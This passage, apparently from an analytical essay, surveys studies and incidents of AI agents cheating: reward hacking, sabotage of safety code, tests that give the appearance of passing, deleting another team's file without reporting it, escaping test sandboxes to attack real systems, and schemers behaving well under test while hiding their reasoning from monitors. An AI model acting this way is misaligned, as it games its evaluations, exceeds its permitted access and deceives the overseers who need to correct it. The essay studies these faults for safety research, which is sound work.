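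Betley and colleagues wrote their bad examples on purpose. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study from Anthropic, used a setup closer to how such a fault might arise by accident. The researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending a program early so that the tests appear to pass. They then trained it on real programming tasks that came from Anthropic's own training and that they knew a model could cheat on. At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its misconduct rose on every other measure, though it hadn't been trained on any of them. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

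Ordinary safety training based on chats then made the model behave well in chats but not in many agent tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated nearly all the time, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The reward was equally wrong with or without this instruction, but the instruction changed what the model learned about its own character, as with the class on computer security.

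The study used tasks with known loopholes and supplied the models with documents about cheating, so it doesn't measure how often this happens in normal training. It does weaken an assumption in the case for tolerating local errors. Developers who find that their reward is slightly wrong on programming tasks can't conclude that only the programming will suffer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic published further research in August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

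### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, is the widest recent comparison of cheating by AI agents. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal lists three forms of cheating: tampering with whatever scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

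The rates for some of the 20 models are:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

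The exact order near the top of the table is uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. But this uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table, so developers' choices make a large difference. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers can't train on them directly, and a good score is less likely to reflect practice for the test. However, the scenarios cover only 11 environments.

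AI models cheat more on harder tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer systems and find a hidden string of characters. Each task has rules about which systems the model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. All five models AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs.

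In one case, a mistake in the setup had made the task impossible. The model tried to reach AISI's own testing systems by writing a program and running it on an outside service on the open internet, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, though AISI thinks it could have succeeded against weaker defences. The model had presumably learned to persist on tasks that have a solution, and it kept trying on one that had no legitimate solution.

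*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested whether instructions could stop models from cheating. It gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, which means that 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. Earlier audits of similar tests had found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs and 0.3% of all runs. A cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the tasks, the models and the audit.

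The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when warned. The kind of cheating also changed, with models searching the web less for published solutions and probing the testing system more. This is a small example of the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, since closing one shortcut shifted some of the cheating to another. But the rules still removed most of the cheating, which supports part of Carlsmith's reply.

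An agent's behavior also depends on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated.

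Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Developers who test agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often they will cheat in teams. In the toy calculation based on Grace's argument, such spread would raise the growth factor g, because each fault that people miss can produce more faults.

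### Whether faults grow with search and ability

Two studies from 2022 measured what happens when a system is optimized harder against a fixed, flawed reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for people, so that they could measure the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements of pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell.

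Simple curves fitted the results. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. The change in true reward was roughly

d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the benefit grows with d and the harm with d², so harm eventually wins. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Using the standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N, log N − (N − 1)/N, the true reward changes as follows:

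| Number of answers compared, N | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

After the peak, it takes a huge amount of further search to lose the earlier gains. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline milder. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its true reward did not start to fall sooner. A KL penalty worked no better than stopping early, which fits the theory about penalties that depend on averages. The experiment shows that overoptimization happens with ordinary learned rewards. It doesn't support the stronger claim that nearly all value disappears, because the answers got worse but not as bad as possible, and a model that writes single answers can't reach many terrible states.

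In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt instead varied the agents' ability by giving them larger networks, longer training, finer control or better observations. They used nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings, including versions of the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues later used. More capable agents tended to earn more proxy reward and often less true reward.

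Sometimes the change was sudden. In the traffic simulation, smaller networks let cars merge onto the highway, while larger ones learned to block the ramp. A researcher who tested only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of the problem. This is the best experimental support for the worry that a tolerable fault can become serious when an AI gets better at finding options, though it comes from small agents in simple worlds.

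In a recent comparison of language models, AISI found no clear relation between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that the details of training matter as well as ability. In Gray Swan's recent comparison, several of the newest and most capable models cheated least. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%.

These findings don't contradict Pan and colleagues, who kept the flawed reward fixed. Developers change the reward, the data and the safety training between models, so comparing released models measures the combined effect of greater ability and attempts at correction. The falling rates support Grace's view that people can correct faults as systems improve, but they aren't evidence that a more capable system would behave equally well if the old faults remained.

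Progress is also uneven. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks outside its assigned task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and simulated every action. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table, but Gray Swan's tasks differ too much from AISI's to show whether the newer version would refrain from these attacks.

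The same rate of cheating can become more dangerous as an agent becomes more capable. A weak agent that breaks a rule once in 100 tasks may delete a file, while a very capable one that does so equally often might hack into another company's computers. In Christiano's terms, ρ, the largest loss a single decision can cause, rises with the agent's abilities, so the acceptable rate of cheating has to fall.

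### From safe tests to dangerous situations

The people in this dispute disagree less about how current models behave than about what that behaviour implies. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what an average person would, he would find it close but probably choose Claude. He is still very worried about future systems, and few people in 2009 would have expected someone so worried about AI to judge a model this favourably.

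Yudkowsky and Soares can point to the insecure code, the test-specific training and the sudden changes in traffic. In each case, a system did well in the situations its designers had checked and badly in some they hadn't. Grace and MacAskill can answer that correction worked as it is supposed to, because researchers noticed most of these faults within months, found partial remedies and made them less frequent. Both readings fit the evidence, because people were still free to notice every fault in these studies and try again.

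Carlsmith tolerates odd motives that don't lead to a bid for power, so the spread of faults matters more to his view than their average rate. If a small fault in programming can turn into sabotage of safety research, odd motives may not stay harmless. But the same experiments also suggest possible remedies, since a change in instructions prevented most of the spread, and a few million tokens of advice improved conduct in situations the advice never described.

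In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real systems during tests that developers had intended to be contained. Faisal describes how OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models got onto the internet through a mistake in another company's test environment and broke into real computers.

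Anthropic attributes its incidents partly to weak security and partly to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The second fault fits the pattern Carlsmith saw in 2025, when AIs misbehaved mostly to finish their work rather than to gain power for its own sake. That is somewhat reassuring about the models' motives, but it offers little reassurance about the consequences, because the incidents involved real computers. The incidents also undermine the first of Carlsmith's four steps, which depends on developers knowing which inputs are safe.

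The TechRadar article *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about situations where more is. The experiments on how faults spread make this a sensible inference. It is less safe to infer honesty in large matters from honesty in small ones, because a schemer could behave honestly in small matters to gain trust.

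Suppose a developer thinks that of 100 possible models, 45 are honest, 45 cheat openly and 10 scheme, behaving perfectly in any test. A test that excludes every open cheat leaves 55 models. The share of honest ones rises from 45% to 82%, so the test is well worth running. But the share of schemers also rises, from 10% to 18%, and repeating the test would never reduce it. To identify schemers, developers need a different kind of evidence, such as signs of hidden intentions in the model's reasoning or internal workings.

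Some of that evidence is becoming harder to get. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models didn't consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often omitted the cheating, and some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This leaves less reasoning to read, so Lindsey's team is working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.
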